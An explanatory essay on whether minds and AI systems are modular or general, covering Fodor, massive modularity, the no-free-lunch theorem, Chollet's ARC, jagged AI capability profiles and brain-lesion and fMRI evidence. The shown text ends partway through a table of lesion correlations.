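# Modular and General Intelligence, and What Each Implies for Uneven AI Abilities

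## What do "modular" and "general" mean when said of a mind?

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about how far a mind consists of specialised parts. Some hold that it is largely a collection of modules, which are mental mechanisms each specialised for one kind of problem, such as recognising faces or working out the grammar of a sentence. Others hold that people rely mainly on abilities that work across all subjects, using the same reasoning for a tax return and a chess game. Both camps use the word "domain" for a class of problems or subject matter, such as faces, grammar or arithmetic, and call a mechanism domain-general when it works in the same way across many domains.

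Many researchers take a position in between. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* started the modern debate, thought that perception and language run on modules but reasoning and planning do not. Later writers defended massive modularity, the view that specialised mechanisms also handle reasoning and planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) traces this history.

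The same dispute has reached artificial intelligence (AI), where several companies are trying to build "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. In December 2025, two of the field's best-known researchers argued in public about the word "general". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. Mark Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, reports that LeCun thinks people believe otherwise because they can only consider problems they can imagine, so they never notice the rest.

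Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that the two men also drew opposite lessons from chess. LeCun thought humans are terrible at chess because searching through possible moves takes speed and memory that brains lack. Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented the game.

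Both remarks about chess can be true, because LeCun was talking about how well people perform a task and Hassabis about the range of things people can learn to do. Much of the argument over "general" is likewise between people who mean different things by the word.

### Three senses of "general"

In one sense, a system is general if it can do many different kinds of thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat general intelligence as skill at using information to reach many different goals in many different settings. They add that it varies by degree along a great many dimensions, since nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weigh skill at grasping objects against skill at verbal puzzles. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks also relied on breadth when they argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Daily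 Nous' summary, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they judged machines as people judge one another, by inferring intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside the head.

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on seemingly unrelated ones. Psychologists call this pattern of correlations the positive manifold. The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what the scores share. It summarises how people differ in their scores, and it need not correspond to any single mechanism in the mind.

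**One learning mechanism for many skills.** Here "general" describes a capacity to learn. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) traces the idea through Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared a child's brain to a notebook with many blank sheets, and John McCarthy, who saw AI as machines that could do tasks nobody had prepared them for. Chollet contrasts them with Marvin Minsky, who pictured the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs and defined AI by the tasks it performs.

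A system can be general in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a company puts a chess engine, a translation program, a route planner and several hundred other programs behind a single menu. The package is broad, but it can't learn a skill that its programmers left out. A newborn child, by contrast, has almost no skills but an enormous capacity to learn.

Test scores can share a common factor even if minds are entirely modular, and a general learning mechanism need not produce one. If people's minds contained only separate modules, but good nutrition in childhood helped every module develop, well-fed people would score higher on every test. A common factor would then appear in the data although the modules share no machinery. If instead everyone had an identical, very powerful learning mechanism, it could not by itself make some people score higher than others, so a statistical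 study of differences in scores would miss it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of current language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which score above the human average on intelligence tests. In people, such scores may go along with wider abilities. But that correlation is among humans, so a machine's score on the same tests does not establish that it can cope with a wide range of situations.

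### Whether people are general

LeCun made his case at length a few months after the podcast in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose co-authors also include Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. The paper rejects two reasons for calling humans general: that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, see, handle tools and think abstractly, and that humans can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. It argues that both reasons are circular because they define generality by what humans can do.

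Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess by human standards, but programs that beat him are not especially hard to write, so they say he is not good at chess by an objective standard. They also cite Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find effortless, such as walking, are hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are much easier for them. Evolution explains this pattern because it equipped humans to survive in the physical world. On this account, humans feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot see what lies outside that equipment.

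Hassabis's answer depends on distinguishing universal intelligence from general intelligence. Universal intelligence, a term from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. General intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, is the capacity to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains have this capacity because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning.

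Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, a real person has limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good objection to the Turing-machine argument, which by itself would make a cheap laptop "extremely general" too, given unlimited memory and the right program. It is weaker against the plainer claim that humans can learn a very wide range of things. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", but they argue that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for, so they reject the label "general".

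Chollet had already chosen the label with this problem in mind. He distinguishes generality, which for him covers tasks within human experience, from universality, which would cover any task anyone could practically tackle in our universe. He does not consider universality a reasonable goal for AI, and he concedes that human cognition is "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but the limited sense seems closer to ordinary usage, since a general hospital does not treat every conceivable illness.

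### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

LeCun also said that "lots of mathematical arguments" support him. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on one of them, the no-free-lunch theorem, a family of results that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. In the version for learning, a learner is any procedure that studies some examples with their correct labels and then guesses the labels of the rest. Micah Goldblum and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that every learner averages exactly 50% on cases it has not seen, if all possible yes-or-no problems count equally.

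An example with three cards shows why. Each card, A, B and C, has "yes" or "no" on its back, so there are eight possible problems. A learner sees the backs of A and B and must guess what is on the back of C. One learner, the Copier, guesses that C matches B. Another, the Contrarian, guesses the opposite of B, and a third, the Optimist, always guesses "yes".

| A, B, C | Copier | Contrarian | Optimist | Chance in a patterned world |
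|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | right | 1/4 |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong | 1/12 |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | right | 1/12 |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | wrong | 1/12 |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | right | 1/12 |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong | 1/12 |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | right | 1/12 |
| no, no, no | right | wrong | wrong | 1/4 |

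Each learner is right in four of the eight problems. No learner could do better, because once A and B are face up, exactly two problems remain possible. These differ only in C, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other.

The result depends on counting all eight problems equally. The last column describes a world in which the three cards all match half of the time. There the Copier is right two times in three (1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4), the Contrarian one time in three, and the Optimist half the time. The Copier now has an advantage because its habit fits that world. Wolpert makes the same point in general form in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). A learner's performance depends on the inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the learner's leanings and the other how probable each problem is. An inner product is found by multiplying the lists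 entry by entry and adding up the results.

Counting every problem equally is odd, because the average then mostly measures success at guessing noise. With thirty cards there are more than a billion possible problems, and in nearly all of them the labels follow no pattern. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call it misguided to assume that all observations are equally possible in any real-world situation. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, are biased towards that structure.

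A learner can favour structured problems without favouring any particular subject. Tor Lattimore and Hutter note in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that people often cite the theorem to show that no general-purpose algorithm can exist. They replace the theorem's equal weighting of problems with one that favours simpler problems, and prove that some learners then beat others on average. Their weighting prefers no class of structured problem over another. But the learners with the best guarantees are computable only "in the limit", so no real machine could run one to the end.

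The mathematics does partly support LeCun's side. For every learner there is some task that it does badly and another learner does perfectly, so every mind has blind spots. But a learner can still be good at most of the problems that come up in the real world, and the theorem doesn't establish how wide that class of problems is.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides finite energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost nothing left for each one, so a specialist should outperform it. By this reasoning, working out how proteins fold and folding laundry are jobs for two different AI systems. The argument is sound if the tasks have nothing in common. If they overlap, learning one can improve performance on another, which psychologists and AI researchers call transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together helps when the tasks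 share structure and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to find out how much the tasks that matter have in common.

### What a mind starts with, what it learns, and how it performs

Claims that a mind is modular can be about the equipment it starts with, the structure it develops by learning, or its measurable performance. People often shift between these meanings.

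Fodor's strict sense of "module" concerns how a mechanism works once it is in place. The most important of the features he listed is informational encapsulation, a mechanism's inability to use information stored elsewhere in the mind. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, because the visual system cannot use the knowledge that they are equal.

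Fodor also thought that modules are innate, but the Müller-Lyer illusion is weaker evidence for that. Adults in Western cultures are more susceptible to it than people in many other cultures, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. What people see growing up apparently shapes the mechanism, even if learning a new fact can't change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "diachronic" module that could accommodate this, because its development varies with its surroundings within limits. Language is the standard example, since children learn whichever language they hear around them, on much the same schedule everywhere.

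Reading is an even stronger example of how a specialised part of the mind can develop from equipment that was not specialised for that job. Some brain injuries impair reading and writing in people whose minds are otherwise normal, which suggests that literate adults have partly separate machinery for these skills. But writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a mechanism for it.

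These stages are easier to tell apart in an AI system. Engineers choose the layout of a neural network and fill it with random numbers, and training then adjusts the numbers until the network performs well. A network that starts with a uniform layout may or may not develop separate parts for separate skills, and we can't tell from its performance whether it has. For example, a student who has spent ten years on law and none on physics will get very uneven marks, but the difference in study can explain them without a "law module".

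### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring skill

Chollet's paper is mainly about this last difficulty, that performance is a poor guide to what produced it. He distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires skill, and he defines intelligence as that efficiency. A full comparison must account for what the system knew at the outset, how much experience it needed, how wide a range of tasks it covers and how far those tasks differ from anything it has met. If two pupils start out knowing the same things and reach the same standard at chess, one after two hundred games and the other after twenty thousand, they are equally skilled but the first is the better learner.

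In people, skill is decent evidence of learning ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a more general capacity to learn it. The inference fails for a program, because its developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Its author, Thomas Evans, had in effect worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the program, so its success reflected his intelligence rather than its own.

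Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to measure learning efficiency. It is a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The puzzles assume only the kind of knowledge he considers innate in humans, such as counting and the idea of an object. The test has had three editions, and the distinction behind it has held up reasonably well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that have attempted the puzzles, found that some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The survey compared running costs, which only roughly indicate how much experience a system needs.

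It is less clear whether the puzzles measure learning ability in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring only aptitude for that class. *Continual-ARC* (2026) addresses a different gap by turning the puzzles into a long stream of tasks. ARC measures learning once, within a single episode, so it cannot show whether a system keeps what it learned or does better on related tasks later.

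Goldfeder and colleagues end up close to Chollet. They want to judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks, but they disagree with him about the word "general" and about using humans as the yardstick. These prominent critics of general intelligence therefore agree with one of its best-known theorists that the capacity to learn matters more than any list of skills.

### Three questions about AI

A system's capability profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. Researchers call a profile jagged when it is very uneven by human standards, with failures on tasks similar to those the system performs expertly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have such profiles, including surprising errors that few humans would make in domains where a system otherwise excels. Either a collection of separate skills or a single learner with uneven experience could produce a jagged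 profile.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff is discontinuous if ability jumps far ahead of the earlier trend. Whether such a jump could happen may depend on whether general intelligence is one thing that a system can acquire all at once or a great many abilities that developers have to build up separately.

The last question is a practical one about how far a test of one ability can be trusted as a guide to the rest. Developers and governments use capability evaluations to find out what an AI system can do, including dangerous things such as helping to make a weapon. No one can test everything, so evaluators have to infer untested abilities from tested ones. Their inferences depend on how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure, which is called construct validity, and on how closely that ability correlates with the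 untested ones.

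## What are the arguments that minds are made of specialised parts?

The modern case for specialised parts begins with perception and language. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) described nine features that tend to occur together in the systems behind these abilities.

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles one narrow class of input, such as faces. |
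| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input arrives. English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise. |
| Limited central accessibility | People are aware of its result but not of the steps on the way. |
| Fast processing | It takes half a second or less. People who repeat speech as they hear it lag by about a quarter of a second. |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. |
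| Shallow outputs | It delivers simple classifications such as "dog", not theoretical ones such as "proton". |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuitry in the brain. |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Damage can impair it and spare the rest of the mind. |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a regular schedule. Most children speak single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24. |

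Fodor called a system modular if it had these features "to some interesting extent", so it did not need all of them, and he gave some more weight than others. Encapsulation matters most, partly because it helps to explain several of the other features. A system that can use only a little information has less to search, so it finishes quickly and its results are simple. Since it cannot take account of what the person wants, it runs whether or not the person wants it to.

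An encapsulated system can still have its own stored information. The mechanism that works out the structure of a sentence, for example, uses the sounds the listener hears and a stored grammar of the language, but nothing else the listener knows. Similarly, the Müller-Lyer illusion persists because the visual system doesn't use the viewer's knowledge that the lines are the same length. Fodor thought encapsulation was useful because an animal that saw what it hoped to see, instead of what was in front of it, would soon die.

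Psychologists dispute how strictly perception meets this standard. In one experiment, a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". Listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle, and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this suggests that speech perception uses context. But the wider evidence that beliefs alter perception is weaker than it looks, because many of the effects could come from judgement, memory or attention instead.

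### Why Fodor excluded reasoning

Fodor called the systems people use for thinking "central systems". His argument that they are not modular has four premises:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling beliefs is an "isotropic" and "Quinean" process.
3. No encapsulated system can carry out an isotropic or Quinean process.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. So central systems are not modules.

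Fodor used "isotropic" to mean that anything a person knows could turn out to bear on any question. Someone wondering whether the neighbours are on holiday might consider the uncollected post, the school calendar or news of an airline strike, and nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. Fodor's own example was that botany constrains astronomy, "if only we could think of ways to make them connect".

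"Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that the support for a belief depends partly on how well it fits with everything else the person believes. Burglars holding the neighbours captive would also explain the uncollected post. That idea is far-fetched only because of our many other beliefs about burglars, neighbours and the street.

Fodor defended premise 2 mostly with cases from the history of science, where evidence from one field has often decided a question in another. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Moderately massive modularity* that science is a bad model for how one person forms beliefs, because it is a social enterprise that needs a great deal of outside support. Barrett and Kurzban add in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) that natural selection favoured mental mechanisms for their effects on survival and reproduction, which do not always require true beliefs.

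These objections weaken the comparison with science, but Fodor's argument requires only that ordinary thinking can draw on more or less anything a person knows, and the holiday example suggests that it can. Defenders of massive modularity have therefore mostly rejected premise 4. They keep the word "module" but no longer require encapsulation.

Fodor found his own conclusion depressing. Scientists make progress by isolating a part of something and studying it, but a process that draws on everything has no parts to isolate. He thought this might be why cognitive science had learned almost nothing about thought.

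### The argument from recurring problems

Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, were the first to extend modules to reasoning. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby based their case on "adaptive problems", which recurred over many generations and whose solution helped people to reproduce. In outline, they argue:

1. Natural selection shaped the human mind.
2. To survive and reproduce, our ancestors had to solve many recurring problems, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators.
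3. Specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so selection would have favoured them.
4. So the mind probably consists largely of specialised mechanisms.

Critics accept premise 1 but dispute premise 3. On premise 1, Woodward and Cowie write in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, "Of course our minds and brains evolved by natural selection!"

*Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) sets out Cosmides and Tooby's arguments that minds are made of specialised parts. They thought that a mechanism with one job can do it better than a general one, which has to compromise between jobs. They also argued that an organism with a purely general mind could not have survived. What counts as a mistake differs between domains. It is incest when choosing a mate, being cheated when trading, and being eaten when near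 a hungry lion. A general learner therefore has no single signal of failure to learn from.

Some useful facts are also impossible to learn in one lifetime. Hamilton's rule, a principle of evolutionary biology, states that selection favours helping a relative only if the number of children the helper loses is less than the number the relative gains multiplied by how closely the two are related. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours giving up one child only if the sibling gains more than two. Nobody could discover this by watching what happens after helping a brother, because the pattern emerges only over many generations.

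Their last reason is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Someone who can choose among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible plans. A system with no prior idea of which are worth considering would have to go through them all.

Samuels replies that even if all of this is right, it does not show that the mind has specialised mechanisms. A general mechanism could come with innate knowledge of what counts as a mistake in each domain, how much to help relatives and which options to consider first. On this view, which he calls the Library Model, the mind has specialised bodies of information, but the same general-purpose procedures use all of them, as one reader can use both a cookery book and a road atlas.

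In a later version of the objection, the library holds specialised programs. A laptop can run a word processor and a chess program on the same chip. Similarly, a few general devices with many programs might solve adaptive problems as well as many specialised devices. Whether such a mind is modular depends on whether a module is a piece of machinery or a program. Samuels points out that Cosmides and Tooby sometimes describe modules as minicomputers and sometimes as parts of one big program.

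Cosmides and Tooby make a good argument against a mind with nothing specialised in it. They point out that a perfectly general problem-solver could use only methods that work in every imaginable situation, and such methods are of little use in any particular one. This resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a learner does better than guessing only if its assumptions suit the problems it meets. But those assumptions could come from either knowledge or separate machinery.

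Samuels also mentions a more general difficulty with arguing that the mind has a particular design because that design would have worked best. Biologists would need to know which traits selection was improving and which alternative designs were available, and they know little about either for the ancestral mind.

### Carruthers's three arguments

Carruthers gave the fullest defence of massive modularity in a 2006 book, *The Architecture of the Mind*. His argument from design concerns how evolution builds complicated things:

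1. Evolution constructs biological systems step by step.
2. A complex system with this history must consist of parts that work independently and can change separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the mind probably consists of such parts throughout.

Premise 2 is sensible, because if every change to face recognition also disrupted balance and hearing, an improvement in one ability would nearly always do more harm than good, and evolution would stall. But Woodward and Cowie reply that many traits cannot change separately. For example, the processes that produce two lungs depend on the ones that give the body two matching sides. Animals with two lungs still evolved, so complex life does not require every trait to be adjustable on its own. The growth of different brain areas also seems to be linked, so selection for one mental ability would probably have altered others.

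*Structural flaws*, a 2008 paper on this argument, also objects that modular design is not necessarily the best design, and that even if it were, this would not show that it evolved. The paper concludes that any good reason for believing in massive modularity must come from elsewhere.

Carruthers's second argument starts from other species. He never states it in one place, but the philosopher Robert Wilson reconstructed it:

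1. Animal minds are massively modular.
2. Human minds came from animal minds by a series of small additions.
3. So human minds are probably massively modular.

*The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (Wilson, 2008), a commentary on the book, questions both the first premise and the step to the conclusion. The evidence about animals mainly shows that they have specialised ways of learning particular things. But Carruthers does not treat such domain specificity as essential to a module, so this evidence does not show that animals have modules in his sense. And even if each small addition left a mind massively modular, a long series of them might not, because small changes can add up.

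The argument from computational tractability is about what any mind could do with limited resources:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Mental computations must finish within the time, energy and other resources that a person has.
3. A computation can do this only if some of the mind's information is out of its reach.
4. So every mental system has some information out of its reach.
5. So the mind is probably massively modular.

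The worry behind premises 2 and 3 is real. Checking whether a hundred beliefs are consistent by trying every combination of true and false would mean testing about 10^30 of them. A computer that tested a billion billion combinations every second would need about 40,000 years.

Samuels objects to premise 3, arguing that the mind can have access to all of its information as long as it doesn't use all of it. A person with a telephone directory can look up any number in it without reading the whole book. Carruthers himself granted in *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008) that research on heuristics (quick rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information) undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity as philosophers usually understand it. He still thought a suitably revised notion of "module" could save the thesis.

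The step from 4 to 5 is no stronger. Barrett and Kurzban presume that no mechanism has access to all the information in the mind. If so, every mechanism meets the condition in 4, however general it is, so the condition cannot distinguish modules from other mechanisms. This argument is the only one of the four that does not rely on evolution, so if it had worked, it would have applied to any mind that computes, whether evolved or engineered.

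### How modules would work together

A mind made only of modules also has to send each piece of information to the right module. Fodor called this the Input Problem. Suppose someone overhears that a cousin has not repaid a loan. The remark might belong to a module for detecting cheats, dealing with family or doing arithmetic. A mechanism that sorted such remarks would need to handle every kind of subject, so it would be general.

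The anthropologist Clark Barrett proposed a way round this, based on how enzymes work. An enzyme encounters thousands of kinds of molecule but acts only on those that fit it. Perceptual systems might likewise put their results into a shared workspace, where each module responds only to inputs of the right form, so no separate mechanism has to sort them.

People also combine subjects in a single thought. Someone might reason that the cousin will be at the wedding, that weddings are expensive and that this is a bad moment to ask for the money. Carruthers argues that the language system combines these subjects, because a sentence can join concepts from any domain. He calls his position "moderately massive" modularity because, in his view, the main arena of conscious thought is not itself a module, although the mind builds it from the resources of modules, above all language.

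These answers are reasonable, though both depend on a workspace or a language that can carry information on any subject. A mind of this kind has many specialised parts, but they share their results much more freely than the sealed systems Fodor described.

### How the meaning of "module" loosened

As modules spread from perception to reasoning, their defenders removed most of Fodor's requirements.

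| Author | What makes something a module | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Having most of the nine features to a fair degree, above all encapsulation | Some of the less important features |
| Carruthers | It can fail while the rest of the mind keeps working, and other systems cannot inspect its inner steps | Encapsulation in Fodor's sense, domain specificity, automatic operation, circuitry of its own |
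| Barrett and Kurzban | Evolution specialised it for a particular function, so it accepts only certain forms of input | Encapsulation, automatic operation |

Carruthers had to drop encapsulation because a module for reasoning must be able to work on a person's beliefs. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, he decides which features of a module to keep by asking what notion of a module the main arguments for massive modularity support. The danger with this method is that a critic who shows that an argument proves less than intended only weakens the definition of "module".

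Barrett and Kurzban argue that Fodor's list was never a good guide to specialisation. Livers, eyes and hair follicles are all specialised, but no list of features would pick out all three, because each has the form that suits its function. They think the same is true of mental mechanisms, and that scientists should ask what each one does with its inputs. They consider the question of whether a system is modular "not useful". Their approach applies even to a working memory buffer, which briefly holds whatever a person is thinking about.

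Barrett and Kurzban's version is so weak that it rules out little. It excludes a mind that consists of a single undifferentiated process, and a mechanism that could handle any information in any way, though they think no such mechanism is possible. They insist that modules are domain-specific, but by "domain" they mean inputs with a certain form, not a subject such as food or family. A mechanism that drew conclusions from sentences on any subject would therefore still be domain-specific, with sentences as its domain, even though it would be very close to what most people call general reasoning.

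Fodor had already noted in 1983 that some psychologists would call any box in a flow chart of the mind a module, and he wanted to defend something "more tendentious". Barrett seems to regret a little having given up encapsulation as the definition. In Cognition and Culture's *'The Shape of Thought' Book Club*, he writes that people have asked him whether things were easier and cleaner with that definition, and that he replies "yes, yes it was". He gave it up because he does not think real minds are so tidy.

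The philosopher David Villena finds massive modularity inadequate as a description of the mind, but thinks the idea can still help researchers guess which specialised abilities to look for. Whether those guesses succeed is a separate question from whether the whole mind is modular.

### Should psychologists abandon the word?

Some evolutionary psychologists have concluded that the dispute is a misunderstanding. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) distinguishes levels at which one can describe a person. For example, a patient complains of back pain, and the doctor explains that a nerve that relays pain signals is misfiring. Both descriptions are right, so it makes no sense to ask which is the true one.

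Pietraszewski and Wertz think that Fodor described the mind at the level of the patient, where there is a "you" who has beliefs and makes decisions, and modules are the parts of the mind that "you" cannot reach or control. Evolutionary psychologists work at the level of mechanisms, where there is no "you" separate from the machinery and no central place where all the information comes together. Every mechanism takes some inputs and not others, so being cut off from the rest of the mind is not unusual.

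On this view, massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic", because evolution produces organisms with specialised functions, along with by-products and random variation, and this includes their minds. Pietraszewski and Wertz recommend that evolutionary psychologists say "functional mechanisms" instead of "modules", and that anyone else who uses the word "module" make clear which level of analysis they mean.

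Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, agrees that people should specify what they mean, but denies that they have merely been talking past each other. Many writers on both sides, including several whom Pietraszewski and Wertz cite in support of their own definition, think of a module mainly as a domain-specific mechanism. This is a claim about mechanisms, and the two sides really disagree about it.

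The claim that mental mechanisms handle only narrow subjects doesn't follow from Darwin's theory either. Egeland illustrates this with the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait from one generation to the next. In the equation's simplest form, the change in the trait's average value is the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. The covariance measures how far organisms with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. With a few further assumptions, biologists can derive Hamilton's rule from the equation, but not the claim about mental mechanisms.

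Egeland's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Pietraszewski and Wertz present their thesis as trivial, but they also describe content-neutral, "domain-general" designs as inadequate for the problems our ancestors faced. The second claim may be correct, but it is not trivial and needs evidence. Egeland also thinks that evolutionary psychology need not defend massive modularity, because natural selection could also have produced a general mechanism.

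### What follows about evolved minds

These arguments support, at most, the conclusion that evolved minds do not start out blank. People must have inherited something suited to the problems their ancestors faced, whether knowledge, procedures or tendencies to learn some things more readily than others. Carruthers adds evidence that infants quickly come to understand a surprising amount about physical objects and other people's minds from very little experience.

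This is also compatible with Fodor's claim that thinking can draw on anything a person knows. A mind could contain hundreds of mechanisms with different evolved functions, some narrow and others as broad as general reasoning. Only the stronger claim that every mechanism of thought is confined to a narrow domain conflicts with this mixture, and none of the arguments establishes that claim.

They also do not show whether people inherit specialised machinery or specialised knowledge. The two are hard to tell apart because they can fail in the same way. Samuels points out that someone who struggles with one kind of reasoning but manages other kinds may lack a module, or may lack the knowledge that a general mechanism would have used.

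## What do brain and behavioural experiments show about specialisation?

Some people who survive a brain injury can no longer recognise faces, although they still recognise other kinds of object. This condition, called prosopagnosia or face blindness, could result from the loss of a face module. A simpler explanation is that the injury slightly damaged a single all-purpose recognition system. All faces have the same basic layout, so telling two of them apart is harder than telling a chair from a dog, and slight damage might impair only the harder task.

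Some people can identify faces but have serious trouble with everyday objects. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar*, a study of acquired face blindness, cites two of them, CK and AW. Their cases count against the idea that faces are simply the hardest objects for a single system, because then nobody could succeed with faces and fail with objects. Psychologists call two opposite patterns of loss a double dissociation, and they treat it as much better evidence for separate mechanisms than either pattern alone.

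It is less clear what the separate mechanism specialises in. The psychologist Martha Farah argued that people usually recognise an object from its parts, such as the legs, seat and back of a chair, but take in a face as a whole. An injury that causes face blindness may therefore destroy a way of seeing that people use mostly for faces, rather than a mechanism that works only on faces.

Other people have lifelong trouble with faces without any injury. According to *Progress in perceptual research*, a review of 238 such cases found that most also had trouble with objects, while a smaller number recognised objects quickly and accurately. Gerlach and Starrfelt had earlier tested ten face-blind people and found related weaknesses with faces and objects. They changed their minds in *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* (2024), after repeating the experiments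 with 21 new people whose object recognition was normal as a group. So a purely face-specific deficit exists, but it is probably not the usual form of lifelong face blindness.

### Areas for language and areas for hard problems

Brain scans of healthy people show similar divisions. Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, can pick out small areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that respond mainly to one kind of thing. The best known is the fusiform face area. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* describes a 14-minute scan that finds each person's areas for faces, scenes, bodies, written words, speech, language and thinking about other people's minds.

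To find the language areas, researchers usually compare a person's brain activity while reading sentences with their activity while reading lists of made-up words. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) review what these areas do in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*. The areas lie mostly on the left side of the brain. They respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are also active when people speak or type. They respond at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else tested, including music, arithmetic and faces. Patients with brain damage mainly in these areas lose language but keep their mathematical ability, general reasoning and understanding of other people.

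A second set of areas, in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes active during almost any difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan named it the multiple-demand network. It lies so close to the language areas that researchers long disagreed about whether Broca's area, a left frontal region linked to speech since 1861, is for language or for difficult thinking in general.

*Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012) tested this by scanning 40 adults. Everyone read sentences and made-up words, and between 13 and 16 people did each of six other tasks, including adding numbers, remembering locations or digits, and overriding an automatic response. Each task had an easy and a hard version.

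Broca's area contains both language-specialised and general-purpose tissue. One patch responded to sentences, and its response changed little with the difficulty of the other tasks. The patches around it responded more strongly to the harder version of every task, whether it involved words, numbers or positions on a grid. Each kind of tissue appeared in at least 90% of participants. The separation was not perfect, because part of the language patch also responded more strongly to the harder versions of the digit-memory task and the Stroop test (in which people must ignore what a printed word means), both of which involve verbal material.

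Scans show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task depends on. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues therefore studied 80 people with lasting brain damage. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with timed puzzles made of shapes and letters. They estimated each patient's pre-injury score from age and a reading test, using a formula they had derived from 33 healthy people. To work out how much of each network a patient had lost, they weighted the damage at every point in the brain by the proportion of healthy people in whom that point belonged to the network.

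The table gives the correlations between the damage and the scores. A negative number means that patients with more damage did worse.

| | Damage to the multiple-demand network | Damage to the language network |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Verbal fluency (listing words that begin with a given letter) | 0.17 | −0.28 |

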